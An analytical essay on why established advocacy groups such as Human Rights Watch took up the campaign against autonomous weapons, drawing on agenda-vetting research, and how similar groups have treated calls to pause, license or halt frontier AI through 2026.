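# Why established advocacy groups took up killer robots, and how they have treated limits on frontier AI

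## What it means for an advocacy group to take up an issue

Advocacy groups cannot campaign on every cause that people bring to them, and their choices often decide whether a cause gets a campaign at all. Political scientists who study those choices have paid close attention to one from 2012 and 2013, when Human Rights Watch and allied disarmament groups took up a demand to ban "killer robots", weapons that would attack targets without a human choosing each one. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *‘Targeting Lethal Weapons’*, call the campaign a puzzle because such weapons barely existed. Cluster munitions, an earlier target of the same groups, had killed tens of thousands of civilians since the 1990s, but killer robots had no identifiable victims, and no government had offered to sponsor a ban on them.

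In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, made a comparable demand about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In an open letter, it asked for a pause in their development. For more than three years, no older advocacy group of Human Rights Watch's standing sponsored that demand.

In September 2026 more than 60 civil society organizations and experts asked governments to halt frontier AI worldwide, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. On 12 November the American consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued five companies to freeze their development of new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Whether either event resembles what Human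 Rights Watch did in 2012 depends on what counts as taking up an issue, a phrase that is ordinarily used loosely.

### Organizations, entrepreneurs and gatekeepers

An established NGO is a non-governmental advocacy organization whose staff, donors and reputation predate the issue in question. Human Rights Watch had a long record on other abuses before anyone there worked on autonomous weapons, and Public Citizen campaigned on drug prices and campaign finance before it sued AI companies. A dedicated AI organization is one founded to work on risks from advanced AI. The two kinds can work together. For example, one of Public Citizen's fellow plaintiffs is the Alliance for Secure AI, which, judging by its name, is a dedicated organization.

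A transnational advocacy network is a set of organizations in several countries that work on related causes and regularly exchange information. It has no membership list or agreed program. Some of its members may form a campaign coalition, a term Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen use for groups with formal ties, a shared mandate and coordinated tactics in pursuit of one outcome. Disarmament groups kept up their network for decades while they formed and dissolved coalitions against landmines, cluster munitions and other weapons.

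New issues usually reach a network through an issue entrepreneur, a person or small group that names a problem and tries to persuade others to campaign on it. The entrepreneurs for killer robots called themselves the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The political scientist Charli Carpenter writes in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* that they had been warning about the weapons since 2004 and that the advocacy community had "virtually ignored" them.

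Carpenter explains such neglect by the decisions of gatekeepers, well-connected organizations whose choice to take up or ignore an issue strongly affects whether others do. *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (Carpenter, 2011) argues that gatekeepers, more than entrepreneurs or states, shape which weapons attract a campaign. In disarmament, it singles out the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. Gatekeepers have the staff, money, political access and credibility that a campaign needs, so smaller groups join the campaigns they back, and an entrepreneur they turn down has few partners. Carpenter calls this selection agenda vetting.

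Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen accept that some organizations matter more than others but think the theory exaggerates their power. They describe a stable core of large and small disarmament groups, and career campaigners, or issue professionals, who move between these groups and take their issues with them. Campaigners and their employers compete for issue control, meaning influence over how a problem is framed and who may work on it. Those who act early tend to gain it. If this account is right, what seems to be an institution's decision may have begun as one well-placed employee's project.

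### Autonomous weapons and frontier AI

Human Rights Watch's page *Killer Robots* describes autonomous weapons systems as ones that "select and apply force to targets based on sensor processing rather than human input." The definition depends on who decides to strike and sets no threshold for how sophisticated the software must be. Human Rights Watch adds that some such systems have existed for years, within narrow limits of place and duration. Its campaign concerns weapons that would go beyond these limits and operate without meaningful human control.

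Frontier AI is harder to define, because the term usually depends on how a model ranks against others. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 no longer is, though any dangers it posed remain. The organizations behind the September 2026 call instead defined frontier AI by its effects. In the text printed in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), the term covers "advanced or autonomous AI models" with the potential to cause severe or widespread harm to people. That wording can still cover older dangerous models, but someone must decide which models have that potential, and companies would certainly contest those decisions.

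### Five ways to limit frontier AI

Limits on frontier AI are rules that would stop, delay or require permission for building or releasing frontier AI systems. They differ in who can lift them and when.

Under licensing, a company needs a regulator's approval before it builds or releases a model, and any company that gets approval can go ahead. The September 2026 signatories' terms come close to this, since advanced models would have to pass an independent assessment against international safety and human rights standards before release. Mandatory testing alone is not licensing. Twenty-two political leaders asked for testing before deployment in a statement of 21 September 2026, but Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) describes no authority that could refuse a release. Going by that account, a company could release its model even if it disliked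 the test results.

A pause stops work for a period. The signatories of the March 2023 letter asked for a halt of at least six months to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported. More than 1,100 people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The AI researcher Andrew Ng opposed even this mild measure, calling it "a terrible idea", according to Fortune (2023).

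A moratorium ends when certain conditions are met, not on a set date. The organizations that signed the 2026 call want development, deployment and sale to stop until governments and companies have met five conditions, including independent certification. This demands much more than a six-month pause, which would end even if the safeguards were still missing, although newspapers use "moratorium" and "pause" interchangeably.

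A prohibition bans a category of system. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organized a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. The labels overlap here too, because the signatories wanted the ban to last only until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and public consent, according to People Matters' *800 leaders sign statement to halt superintelligent AI research*. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) called the same demand both a pause and a moratorium. It differs from the 2026 call mainly in what it would stop. The 2025 signatories wanted to forbid a kind of system that nobody had built, so a company could have complied while still selling and improving its existing products, which the 2026 signatories also wanted stopped.

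Finally, a court order can bind particular companies without any new law. The nonprofit groups that sued in November 2026 asked a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the AI division of SpaceX, from developing or deploying new models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Such an order would not restrict other developers. A court order can also work like the other forms of limit. In September, Florida asked the judge in its own suit against OpenAI to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, which would work much like a license for a single firm.

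### A scale of adoption

Issue adoption is an organization's decision to commit its name, staff or money to a specific demand. Organizations commit to different degrees, so placing them on a scale is more informative than a yes-or-no count.

| Step | What the organization does in public | What it commits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Comments on the demand, for instance in an interview or a report | Some staff time |
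| 2 | Signs a demand that others drafted | Its name |
| 3 | Makes a demand of its own and puts staff or litigation behind it | Its name and part of its budget |
| 4 | Leads a coalition whose goal is a treaty or a law | The same, usually for years, along with its standing among partners |

Each rating on the scale applies to one organization and one demand. A group can lead a treaty campaign on one weapon and have no public position on another. The scale measures only commitment, so a group at step 4 may achieve nothing.

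Step 0 needs some caution, because an organization that has never heard of a demand looks the same from outside as one that debated it for a month and turned it down. Agenda vetting consists largely of such rejections, and researchers usually need interviews to tell the two cases apart.

A signature, at step 2, shows that an organization is willing to be publicly associated with a demand, but not that anyone there will go on to work on it. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group, signed the moratorium call and publicized its support. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a March 2026 statement about keeping humans in charge of AI, lists the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA as endorsers alongside the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI. The list does not show which organizations helped draft the statement and which only signed it. Signatory counts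 can also overstate the number of organizations involved. The "60+" figure for the September call, for example, includes individual experts.

Steps 3 and 4 are the hardest to tell apart. *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) announces Public Citizen's suit, and a coalition is part of step 4. But the four plaintiffs want an order against five defendants, and the suit itself does not seek a treaty or a statute. Judged by the lawsuit alone, Public Citizen is at step 3. Suing still takes far more commitment than giving a signature, because a plaintiff has to sustain its case against some of the richest companies in the world.

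Human Rights Watch's work on autonomous weapons covers the whole range of steps. In 2010 it was at step 0 or barely above it, and Carpenter describes years in which it paid the subject very little attention despite lobbying by the entrepreneurs. By the end of 2012 it had reached step 3, with a published report that called for a ban. In April 2013 it was at step 4, as a founder of the coalition that opened its public campaign in London that month. Within a month of the report, nine well-known organizations had joined a steering committee, and by mid-May 2013 the campaign had 29 member organizations. Human Rights Watch moved up the steps quickly, and Carpenter describes no long middle period in which it put its name to other people's statements.

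Human Rights Watch has stayed at step 4. In May 2025 two of its staff, Mary Wareham and Bonnie Docherty, were still giving statements on killer robots to a UN General Assembly meeting. Its demand has loosened somewhat, from the ban it called for in 2012 to a treaty that would "prohibit and restrict" such weapons.

### AI as a subject and limits as a demand

By 2026 many established NGOs worked on AI in some form, but far fewer had asked anyone to stop building it. A count of AI programs or reports will therefore badly overstate support for limits on frontier AI.

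The gap was visible at the UK government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, which was called largely because of the dangers of frontier models. In a statement published by the AI Now Institute, civil society participants asked for regulation of harms they considered well established. Their examples included management software that influences workers' pay and autonomy, automated decisions about access to social benefits, biometric systems in migration, security and schools, and image analysis that feeds into medical diagnoses. These are serious demands, but a government could meet them all without slowing the training of any frontier model. Likewise, a six-month pause on new models would not help a claimant whom an old, simple program had wrongly cut off from benefits.

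Groups with limited staff therefore have to choose between the two agendas, and work on one does not count as progress on the other. The choice can even turn into rivalry if campaigners come to believe that talk of future catastrophe distracts officials from present injuries.

Both kinds of demand circulated in 2026. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, dated 17 June, concerned AI in military targeting. On 2 October, three days after the moratorium call, 80 organizations and experts endorsed MAP-AI's *Centering human rights in AI governance*, an open letter on human rights in AI rules. Of the three documents, only the moratorium call centered on a halt to frontier development.

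Earlier work on AI may still make it easier for a group to demand limits later. The organizations behind the moratorium call presented it as the outcome of their own record of documenting harms from AI and asking for binding rules, which companies had fought. They could bring expertise and contacts to the new demand, much as disarmament groups brought theirs from landmines to killer robots. But working on a subject and making a particular demand are separate decisions, and organizations with the same background have made the second one differently. Human Rights Watch, for example, is at step 4 on autonomous weapons, a demand that concerns AI directly, but this does not show whether it would support a halt to frontier models.

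## Research on which causes get taken up, 1998–2014

From the late 1990s, political scientists tried to explain why organizations with similar expertise often back different demands. They first looked at the causes themselves, since some wrongs are easier to campaign on than others. Later they looked at the organizations that choose the causes and the ties between them. This shift matters for killer robots because, by the early criteria, hardly anyone should have wanted to campaign against them.

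### Harm, blame and a simple story

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink popularized the idea of the transnational advocacy network in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). They described its members as people with shared values who often work for changes that bring them no obvious benefit. They argued that members tend to campaign against bodily harm to vulnerable individuals, especially when a short, clear causal chain links the harm to someone who is to blame.

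A guard who beats a prisoner fits this description. A lender whose loan conditions push a government to cut a food subsidy, after which some children go hungry, fits it less well. More people may suffer in the second case, but the blame is divided among the lender, the finance ministry and a bad harvest, and a campaigner needs several minutes to explain how.

According to *New human rights issues understanding their contentious rise*, most cases in which victims of abuse win outside support have similar features. The perpetrator is a state, the abuse usually involves death, torture or discrimination, and the state inflicts it fairly directly. Governments already acknowledge the standard that was violated, so the victims have to publicize the violation and get major organizations to act. Someone who objects to a weapon that no treaty mentions must first convince people that using it would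 be wrong.

Landmines suited a campaign on every count. Activists could show photographs of amputees, publish yearly numbers of victims and state their goal in one line, a total ban on making, stockpiling and using the weapon. Killer robots had injured nobody, and if one did, a commander, a programmer and a manufacturer could each blame the others. Frontier AI does no better by these criteria. The harms its critics fear most lie in the future, and many people would come between the company that trains a model and the person it eventually hurts.

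### Competing for a patron

In *The Marketing of Rebellion* (2005), Clifford Bob studied movements that look for help abroad, among them the Ogoni of Nigeria and the Zapatistas of Mexico. Far more movements want help than the major organizations can support, so the movements compete for it. A movement needs its patron much more than the patron needs any one movement, because a few gatekeepers hold most of the resources in human rights work, as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen summarize his finding.

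Movements therefore adapt their message to the patron. People who are fighting an oil company over land can present themselves as victims of pollution to an environmental group and as a persecuted minority to a human rights group. If neither version fits the work those groups already do, the movement will probably get no support, however strong its case. Bob later wrote about South Asia's Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste system. Leading human rights organizations long neglected their mistreatment. India alone has about 160 million Dalits, so a shortage of victims cannot explain the neglect.

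Bob argues that a gatekeeper's power comes from what it owns. This explains why its support is valuable, but it does less to explain why other organizations that have their own money and staff would copy its choices.

### Position in the network

Charli Carpenter came to the subject through the case of children born of wartime rape. They were vulnerable, and the crime behind their situation was plain, yet she found that the human rights network treated them as a non-issue. In two articles in 2007, she asked why advocates leave some issues alone. Earlier scholars had seldom faced this question because they had mostly started from existing campaigns.

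She argued that an organization's influence over the agenda depends on its position among other organizations. She previewed her 2014 book *"Lost" Causes* on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, where she credited Bob's work as her starting point but denied that the power to vet the agenda is "an intrinsic attribute of organizations". If two groups have the same budget, but one works alone while the other shares committees and projects with everyone in the field, the second group's decisions will spread further.

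An invented example shows how much this can matter. Ten groups work on related causes. Two are hubs with ties to all the others, and eight are small groups with few ties. Once one hub joins a campaign, all the other groups join too. An entrepreneur who persuades a hub therefore gains ten adopters, while persuading a small group gains her only one.

A hub is therefore worth approaching even when it is unlikely to accept. Suppose a small group is certain to accept and yields one adopter, while a hub accepts one time in eight but yields ten adopters when it does. The hub's average yield is 1.25 adopters, and it remains higher than the small group's as long as the hub's chance of accepting is above one in ten. Approaching both hubs raises the chance of at least one acceptance to about 23 percent if they decide independently, though hubs that talk to each other every week may not.

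If both hubs refuse, the entrepreneur has to win over the small groups one at a time. Even if all eight agree, her campaign lacks the two members that governments are most likely to listen to. She would probably recruit fewer, because the small groups may take the hubs' refusal as a reason to stay out. Carpenter expects a "bandwagoning effect" once one or two key players join, and fewer new campaigns when they do not.

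In this example, one of two equally serious problems could end up with ten supporters and the other with one, only because their promoters approached different offices.

### Finding the hubs

To test the idea, Carpenter had to identify the central organizations in a network that has no membership list. She used surveys of people in the field and hyperlink analysis, in which a researcher starts with the websites of known groups, follows their links to other sites and records which sites link to which. The simplest measure of network centrality is the number of groups that link to an organization. Other measures give extra weight to links from groups that are themselves well connected.

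Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen used the same technique in their own study and valued it for mapping ties between distant organizations before starting slower work such as interviews. They then asked representatives of the highest-scoring groups whom they considered important, both then and in the past. Surveys and interviews can reveal influence that links between websites don't show, because a respected organization may have an old website with few links, or its staff may work mostly by telephone.

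A link is weak evidence of influence. A small group may link to Human Rights Watch because it once cited a report, with no intention of joining its campaigns. A single map can also record alliances that last only a few months. A bigger problem is that a successful campaign can make a group more central. Human Rights Watch helped found the landmine campaign in 1992, and the campaign's success must have brought it partners. Its central place in the following decade was partly a result of that success, so a map drawn then cannot show how far its centrality had contributed to the campaign's success. Separating the two effects would take maps from before and after each campaign.

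### Four weapons

Carpenter's 2011 article compares two weapons that states had already banned with two that campaigners were largely ignoring. One of the neglected weapons was depleted uranium, a dense metal that armies use in armor-piercing shells.

| Weapon | Harm to people | Position in early 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Many known victims | Treaty ban in force since 1999 |
| Blinding lasers | None when states banned them, as the weapon was still in development | Banned in 1995 |
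| Depleted uranium | Critics blamed it for illness among thousands of people in conflict zones | No serious consideration of a ban |
| Autonomous weapons | None, as the weapon was still in development | No serious consideration of a ban |

The presence or absence of victims cannot explain which weapons attract campaigns. Blinding lasers attracted a campaign before depleted uranium did, even though depleted uranium was already associated with suffering. The lasers were also banned before they had any known victims. Carpenter attributes much of the pattern to decisions inside the best-connected organizations.

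The laser case supports her. States adopted the ban as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which they would later discuss autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch credits the protocol in part to "concerted outreach" by its own staff, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the ICRC's partner societies in individual countries. A 1994 ICRC brochure was titled *Gas 1918 … Lasers 1990s?*, linking an unfamiliar weapon to one that governments had long condemned. Human Rights Watch has an interest in presenting itself as effective, but both organizations were clearly involved early.

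Blinding lasers are also a good comparison for autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch later found that critics had raised the same concerns about both, including danger to civilians, the risk that the weapons would spread, and conflict with the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that appeals to humanity and public conscience where no specific rule applies. The hubs raised such concerns about lasers in the 1990s but until 2011 declined to raise them about robots.

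Depleted uranium is a less convincing case, because Keck and Sikkink's theory can also explain its neglect. A landmine injures someone instantly, and a photograph can show the wound. An illness that appears years after exposure to metal dust could have other causes, and scientists can argue over each patient. Responsibility is hard to trace, so a campaign would have been difficult even with a hub's support. Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons differ in a similar way, though less sharply. The victims of a blinding laser are easy to picture before anyone has used one, while an autonomous weapon might kill a soldier in much the same way as an ordinary missile.

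There is also a risk of circularity, because a campaign that Human Rights Watch and the ICRC both support is almost by definition a major one, so their support cannot separately explain its importance. The better test is whether organizations that had ignored a cause take it up after a hub does, and whether they would have done so anyway. Four cases cannot settle that, and Carpenter made only the modest claim that the hubs' decisions were "an important influence". Her blog post about the article, *On Why There is No International Law Against Using Very Large Rocks* (Carpenter 2011), gave relations within advocacy networks about as much weight as relations between advocacy groups and states.

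Carpenter's 2011 comparison was soon out of date, because Human Rights Watch called for a ban on autonomous weapons the next year. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen note that depleted uranium, blinding lasers, autonomous weapons and explosive weapons all had "zero salience" in the disarmament network in Carpenter's 2009 data, and say that campaigns on all four followed within a few years. Blinding lasers do not belong on that list, because states had banned them fourteen years earlier and campaigners had little left to ask for. But autonomous weapons did become the subject of a major campaign, without any war or disaster to draw attention to them. This is consistent with Carpenter's theory, because a hub changed its mind, but her 2011 comparison does not explain the timing of that change.

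### Asking the people who choose

In *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), Carpenter, Duygulu, Montgomery and Rapp looked more closely at how hubs choose causes. They held focus groups with practitioners in human security, a field concerned with threats to people more than to states. Focus groups suit the subject because participants must explain their reasons to colleagues who know the work and can disagree. The article cites a statistic for agreement among several raters and a software toolkit for coding text, which suggests that more than one person classified what the participants said.

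The participants named five sets of factors. The invented questions in the table show how each might come up if someone proposed a ban on killer robots.

| Factor | A question it might raise |
|---|---|
| Traits of the entrepreneur | Are these academics credible, and do they know how to run a campaign? |
| Traits of the adopter | Does this fit our mandate, and is anyone free to work on it? |
| Political context | Is there a conference or a crisis that would make governments listen? |
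| Traits of the issue | Who has been hurt, and can we explain the problem in a sentence? |
| Relations within the network | Who already works on this, and would our partners join us or object? |

When participants discussed specific candidate issues, they relied much more consistently on the last two factors, the traits of the issue and relations within the network. General remarks about how organizations choose may reflect what people think they ought to consider. Judging a particular proposal is closer to what happens in a staff meeting, although focus group participants aren't committing any money. Some motives are also hard to admit in front of peers, so a campaigner is more likely to say that a cause has no clear victims than that it would help a rival's career.

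The finding partly supports Keck and Sikkink, since practitioners do ask about victims and blame. But Carpenter and her colleagues argue that relations within the network are more fundamental, because they help determine how practitioners see an issue's traits. In a comment under her post on Duck of Minerva, Carpenter gave the example of armed drones, which have a human operator, and autonomous weapons, which do not. She wrote that it mattered how closely people linked the two issues, and which they associated with conflict prevention and which with humanitarian law. Whether a weapon is treated as a problem for lawyers or for peace groups depends on who takes it up, rather than on its hardware.

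The influence could also run the other way. Groups that knew each other from the landmine campaign may have taken up cluster munitions together because both weapons leave explosives in the ground that injure civilians. The similarity between the weapons would then have mattered first, and the ties would only have made cooperation easier. Practitioners mention both factors, so their answers do not show which one shapes the other.

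### What the theory predicts, and where it is weak

If Carpenter is right, the severity of a problem and the persistence of those who raise it are poor predictors of whether it gets a campaign. A cause can go without a campaign for years while the hubs in its field decline it. Once one hub accepts it, others should follow quickly, as they did with killer robots. Hubs should also prefer causes that suit their existing partners and do not intrude on another group's work.

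For frontier AI, the theory implies that one signature from a hub organization should count for more than sixty from organizations at the edges of their networks, and that the useful evidence is the order in which organizations join. The theory is harder to apply here than in disarmament because human rights, consumer and environmental groups belong to different networks with different hubs. An organization that leads one network may have little influence over the others.

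The history of earlier disarmament campaigns, as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen tell it, gives the theory mixed support. Six organizations formed the landmine campaign's steering committee in October 1992. The ICRC, a hub that should have led according to the theory, was not among them. It had spent decades documenting the harm that mines do, but its leaders doubted that a total ban was wise and preferred to require mines that would destroy themselves after a conflict. It endorsed the ban only in February 1994, when the campaign was well under way. But Human Rights Watch, also a hub, was one of the six founders, and Carpenter requires only one or two hubs.

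Cluster munitions fit better, since a smaller organization proposed a ban first, but a ban did not become the common demand until Human Rights Watch supported it. Handicap International proposed one as early as 1998. Human Rights Watch initially opposed a ban because many countries that used the weapons were not properly applying existing laws, and it asked for a moratorium on production and sale instead. The coalition against cluster munitions, formed in 2003, also began by seeking a moratorium but soon moved to a complete ban.

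Small arms are the hardest case for Carpenter's account to explain. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International tried to build momentum for a global campaign on these weapons. One of the organizations Carpenter identifies as hubs was leading, but few groups responded because they were busy with landmines. A network on small arms formed in October 1998, after governments had signed the landmine treaty. When Human Rights Watch officials later hesitated to seek a prohibition on arms transfers because they feared the American gun lobby, Amnesty and Oxfam set up their own coalition in 2003. A hub's support may therefore achieve little when other groups are busy, and other large organizations can work around its reluctance. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen draw on this history for their rival account, which gives gatekeepers less weight.

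The ten-group example can show why the two accounts are hard to tell apart. If a hub instead joins once three small groups have, for fear of losing its say over the campaign, then three successful pitches to small groups bring in the hubs, and the hubs bring in everyone else. The campaign again has ten members with two famous groups at its center, so a researcher who arrives afterwards sees the same thing in either case. To tell who led, the researcher would need to know when each group joined and what its staff were thinking at the time.

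Another weakness is that researchers mostly learn about causes that somebody has already taken up, because successful campaigns leave treaties and archives, while a rejected pitch may leave only an unanswered email. Nobody knows how many causes people have pitched to Human Rights Watch, what share it accepted, or whether the rejected ones were weaker.

Carpenter tried to correct for this by deliberately studying neglected causes. Her 2011 article cites James Mahoney and Gary Goertz's "possibility principle", under which researchers should count a case as negative only if the outcome under study could have occurred but did not. Weapons suit this rule because the list of those that states might ban is reasonably short, unlike a list of all the world's neglected wrongs. The book adds two cases from outside disarmament, a campaign to make amends to civilians harmed in lawful military operations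 and one to ban infant male circumcision. E-International Relations' *Review* of the book highlights its treatment of neglect as well as success.

All these causes still had promoters active enough for a researcher to notice them. Researchers would miss a problem that nobody had pitched, and it could have gone unnoticed for reasons unrelated to gatekeepers.

Carpenter's theory is also difficult to refute. In the same discussion on the blog Duck of Minerva, she accepted that network effects do not always outweigh other explanations and said that they combine with other factors differently from case to case. That is probably true, but with five sets of factors available, a scholar can explain almost any decision once it is known. A stricter test would be to ask practitioners to rate a list of candidate causes, then check several years later which ones their organizations had adopted.

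The autonomous weapons case comes closest to such a test. Carpenter had followed it since 2007, so she could not have chosen it because it led to a campaign. In 2009 she asked advocates in leading disarmament organizations what they thought of it. They gave her their reasons while they were still refusing to take up the issue, so the campaign's later success could not have affected their recollections.

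## Why disarmament groups declined autonomous weapons, 2004–2011

Academics were the first to ask disarmament groups to campaign against autonomous weapons. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield University, had no advocacy experience when he began calling for a "global code of conduct" on the weapons in 2007. That year the philosopher Robert Sparrow published an article titled *Killer Robots*. In 2009 the two founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the media scholar Peter Asaro. The four then sought support from the most powerful disarmament organizations.

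Carpenter writes in World Politics Review that the committee began raising the alarm in 2004, but it did not exist until 2009. She may have been thinking of earlier work by one of its members. A better starting point is 2007, when Sharkey's appeal and Sparrow's article appeared and Carpenter herself began to follow the issue.

If disarmament groups neglected autonomous weapons from 2004 until Human Rights Watch acted in 2012, the eight-year delay would suggest deep resistance. If the neglect began in 2007, it is less strange, because Handicap International also waited about five years for a coalition to form behind its proposal to ban cluster munitions, even though those weapons were killing people the whole time.

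### What the groups knew and what they turned down

It is unclear whether the academics first asked for a ban or for regulation. Carpenter writes that advocates ignored their calls for a ban. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen say that the committee wanted regulation, and Sharkey's code of conduct fits their description better. Asaro favored a ban later. In Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020), his solution was "Ban them." If the early demand was for regulation, the groups were declining something harder to campaign on than a ban, because they would have had to argue with governments about degrees of autonomy and the programming of robots, which the academics understood far better than the groups did.

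Richard Moyes, an experienced campaigner, did want a ban early on. He worked at Landmine Action, a British group that later became Action on Armed Violence, and had helped persuade larger organizations to seek a complete ban on cluster munitions. In March 2008 New Scientist ran an article headed *Anti-Landmine Campaigners Turn Sights on War Robots*, which reported that he hoped to campaign against autonomous weapons once the campaign on cluster munitions was over. The headline was premature, because Moyes found little support for the idea among his own colleagues.

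Autonomous weapons had zero salience in Carpenter's 2009 data, and in spring 2011 no NGO had them formally on its agenda. The 2011 statement must refer only to established NGOs, because the robot arms committee was an NGO that had already existed for two years.

Some groups had probably never considered the issue. Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, told a London conference of NGOs that she had first learned of efforts to build fully autonomous weapons "a couple of years ago", while writing an article about drones (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2013). Her husband, Steven Goose, directed the arms division at Human Rights Watch. If she remembered the date correctly, people had been warning about these weapons for about four years before she heard of them, even though she was one of the best-connected people in the field.

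Information about autonomous weapons was fairly easy to find. Carpenter's 2011 article cites a February 2008 Scientific American piece about Sharkey's warnings and several academic papers on the ethics of military robots. But the discussion was mainly among roboticists, philosophers and lawyers, whose work disarmament campaigners had little reason to read.

According to Carpenter's account, as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen summarize it, Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) knew about autonomous weapons but declined to take up the issue.

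### "Too science-fiction"

The two organizations dismissed autonomous weapons as "too science-fiction". This is the best-documented reason for the refusals, because Carpenter was talking to advocates while they were still refusing. Researchers have inferred most of the other reasons from circumstances or from what people said later.

The phrase could cover two worries. Staff may have thought the weapons were so remote that work on them would waste money. They may also have feared that military lawyers and diplomats, whose trust they needed, would doubt their reports if the ideas seemed to come from films.

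Remoteness alone had not stopped these organizations from campaigning against blinding lasers, and Human Rights Watch later held up the laser ban as a model. Its *Precedent for Preemption*, a memorandum to delegates at the UN weapons talks, conceded that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist but said that they were "years, not decades, away", citing precursor systems and military planning documents as evidence. By that standard, an organization can reasonably oppose an unbuilt weapon if there are signs that someone will soon build it. Human Rights Watch's staff may not have seen such signs in 2009, or may not have looked for them.

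Fear of ridicule explains the groups' reluctance better for autonomous weapons than for lasers, since popular films had made murderous robots a familiar joke. But the weapons were just as strongly associated with those films after the groups changed their minds. Good Authority's *The Skynet Factor* says that press coverage of a UN meeting on the weapons was full of science fiction references, including a stock photo of attacking Terminators. The campaigners had even put "killer robots" in their name. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen credit Williams with coining the term, though Sparrow had used it as a title in 2007.

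It is difficult to say how much the films mattered. Carpenter later noted in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) that scholars had rarely used observational data to study how popular culture affects policy. Calling the issue "too science-fiction" may also have been a polite way to end a conversation with a visiting professor when the real obstacle was lack of time.

### No victims, and no free staff

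Humanitarian disarmament, which means campaigning against weapons because they harm people, depends on evidence of that harm. The small arms campaign's "Million Faces" petition collected the stories of people who had suffered gun violence. The campaign against nuclear weapons adopted the same approach in 2010, gathering testimony and medical reports from survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Campaigners could not have gathered similar evidence about autonomous weapons.

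Victims were neither necessary nor sufficient for a weapon to attract a campaign. Blinding lasers had attracted one without them. Explosive weapons, such as heavy bombs and shells fired into towns, had killed civilians for decades, and the UN Secretary-General had expressed concern about them in May 2009, but they also had zero salience in Carpenter's data for that year.

Explosive weapons still got a campaign sooner. On 29 March 2011, a network against their use in populated areas formed in Geneva. Moyes and Thomas Nash, who had coordinated the coalition against cluster munitions, led it. Around that time, no established NGO had autonomous weapons on its agenda. Moyes had wanted to campaign on both weapons but began with the one that was already killing people, which suggests that the lack of victims from autonomous weapons at least delayed work on them.

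Work on cluster munitions also explains part of the delay. Nash told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that until August 2010, when the treaty banning the weapons came into force, members of the coalition were busy pressing governments to ratify it. He was explaining why they had paid little attention to nuclear weapons, but any campaign on autonomous weapons would have needed many of the same people. Moyes's comments in 2008 support this explanation, since he put autonomous weapons next in line after cluster munitions.

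Lack of time explains the groups' decisions well up to the summer of 2010 but poorly afterwards, when campaigners had time for new work and spent it on explosive and nuclear weapons. Human Rights Watch took up autonomous weapons in 2012, while both of those campaigns were still under way. Workload therefore affected the order in which groups took up causes more than whether they took them up.

### The wrong people to ask

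According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, a disarmament campaigner has to know, among other things, international law, UN protocols, military data, and the procedures and customs of diplomatic meetings. The robot arms committee's founders knew about robotics and ethics, so a partner would have had to supply much of the rest for people it had never worked with. Established groups found it easier to keep working with one another because they already had shared routines and trusted each other's staff.

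The academics were also poorly placed to publicize the issue. Carpenter's *Networks in Arms* distinguishes relatively isolated networks devoted to a single weapon from the wider network of groups that work on human security. A committee that deals only with robots has few chances to meet the people who decide what a large human rights organization will work on next. That would help explain why Williams missed the subject for so long.

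But inexperience cannot be the whole explanation, because even an insider could evidently fail if his employer did not want the issue. Unlike the academics, Moyes knew the treaties and the diplomats, and he had worked on landmines and cluster munitions with many of the people whose support he would need. He still could not interest his own organization in autonomous weapons in 2008 or in explosive weapons in 2009. He got further only after he left in 2011 to start a new group with Nash.

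### Robots that might spare civilians

Some experts thought that autonomous weapons could make war less deadly for civilians. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that a machine feels no fear or anger and might therefore obey the laws of war more reliably than a soldier. He set out the idea in a 2008 working paper, *Governing Lethal Behavior*, while the academics were looking for partners.

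In a speech in September 2011, the ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger, said that the main challenge was to ensure that automated systems could distinguish between civilians and combatants, as the law requires. Their ability to do so would depend on their sensors and programming. He also asked his audience to consider the possible advantages, including fewer accidental civilian casualties. The speech came at the end of the period, so it is weak evidence of why the ICRC had refused earlier, but it does show that he still had reservations about condemning the weapons outright.

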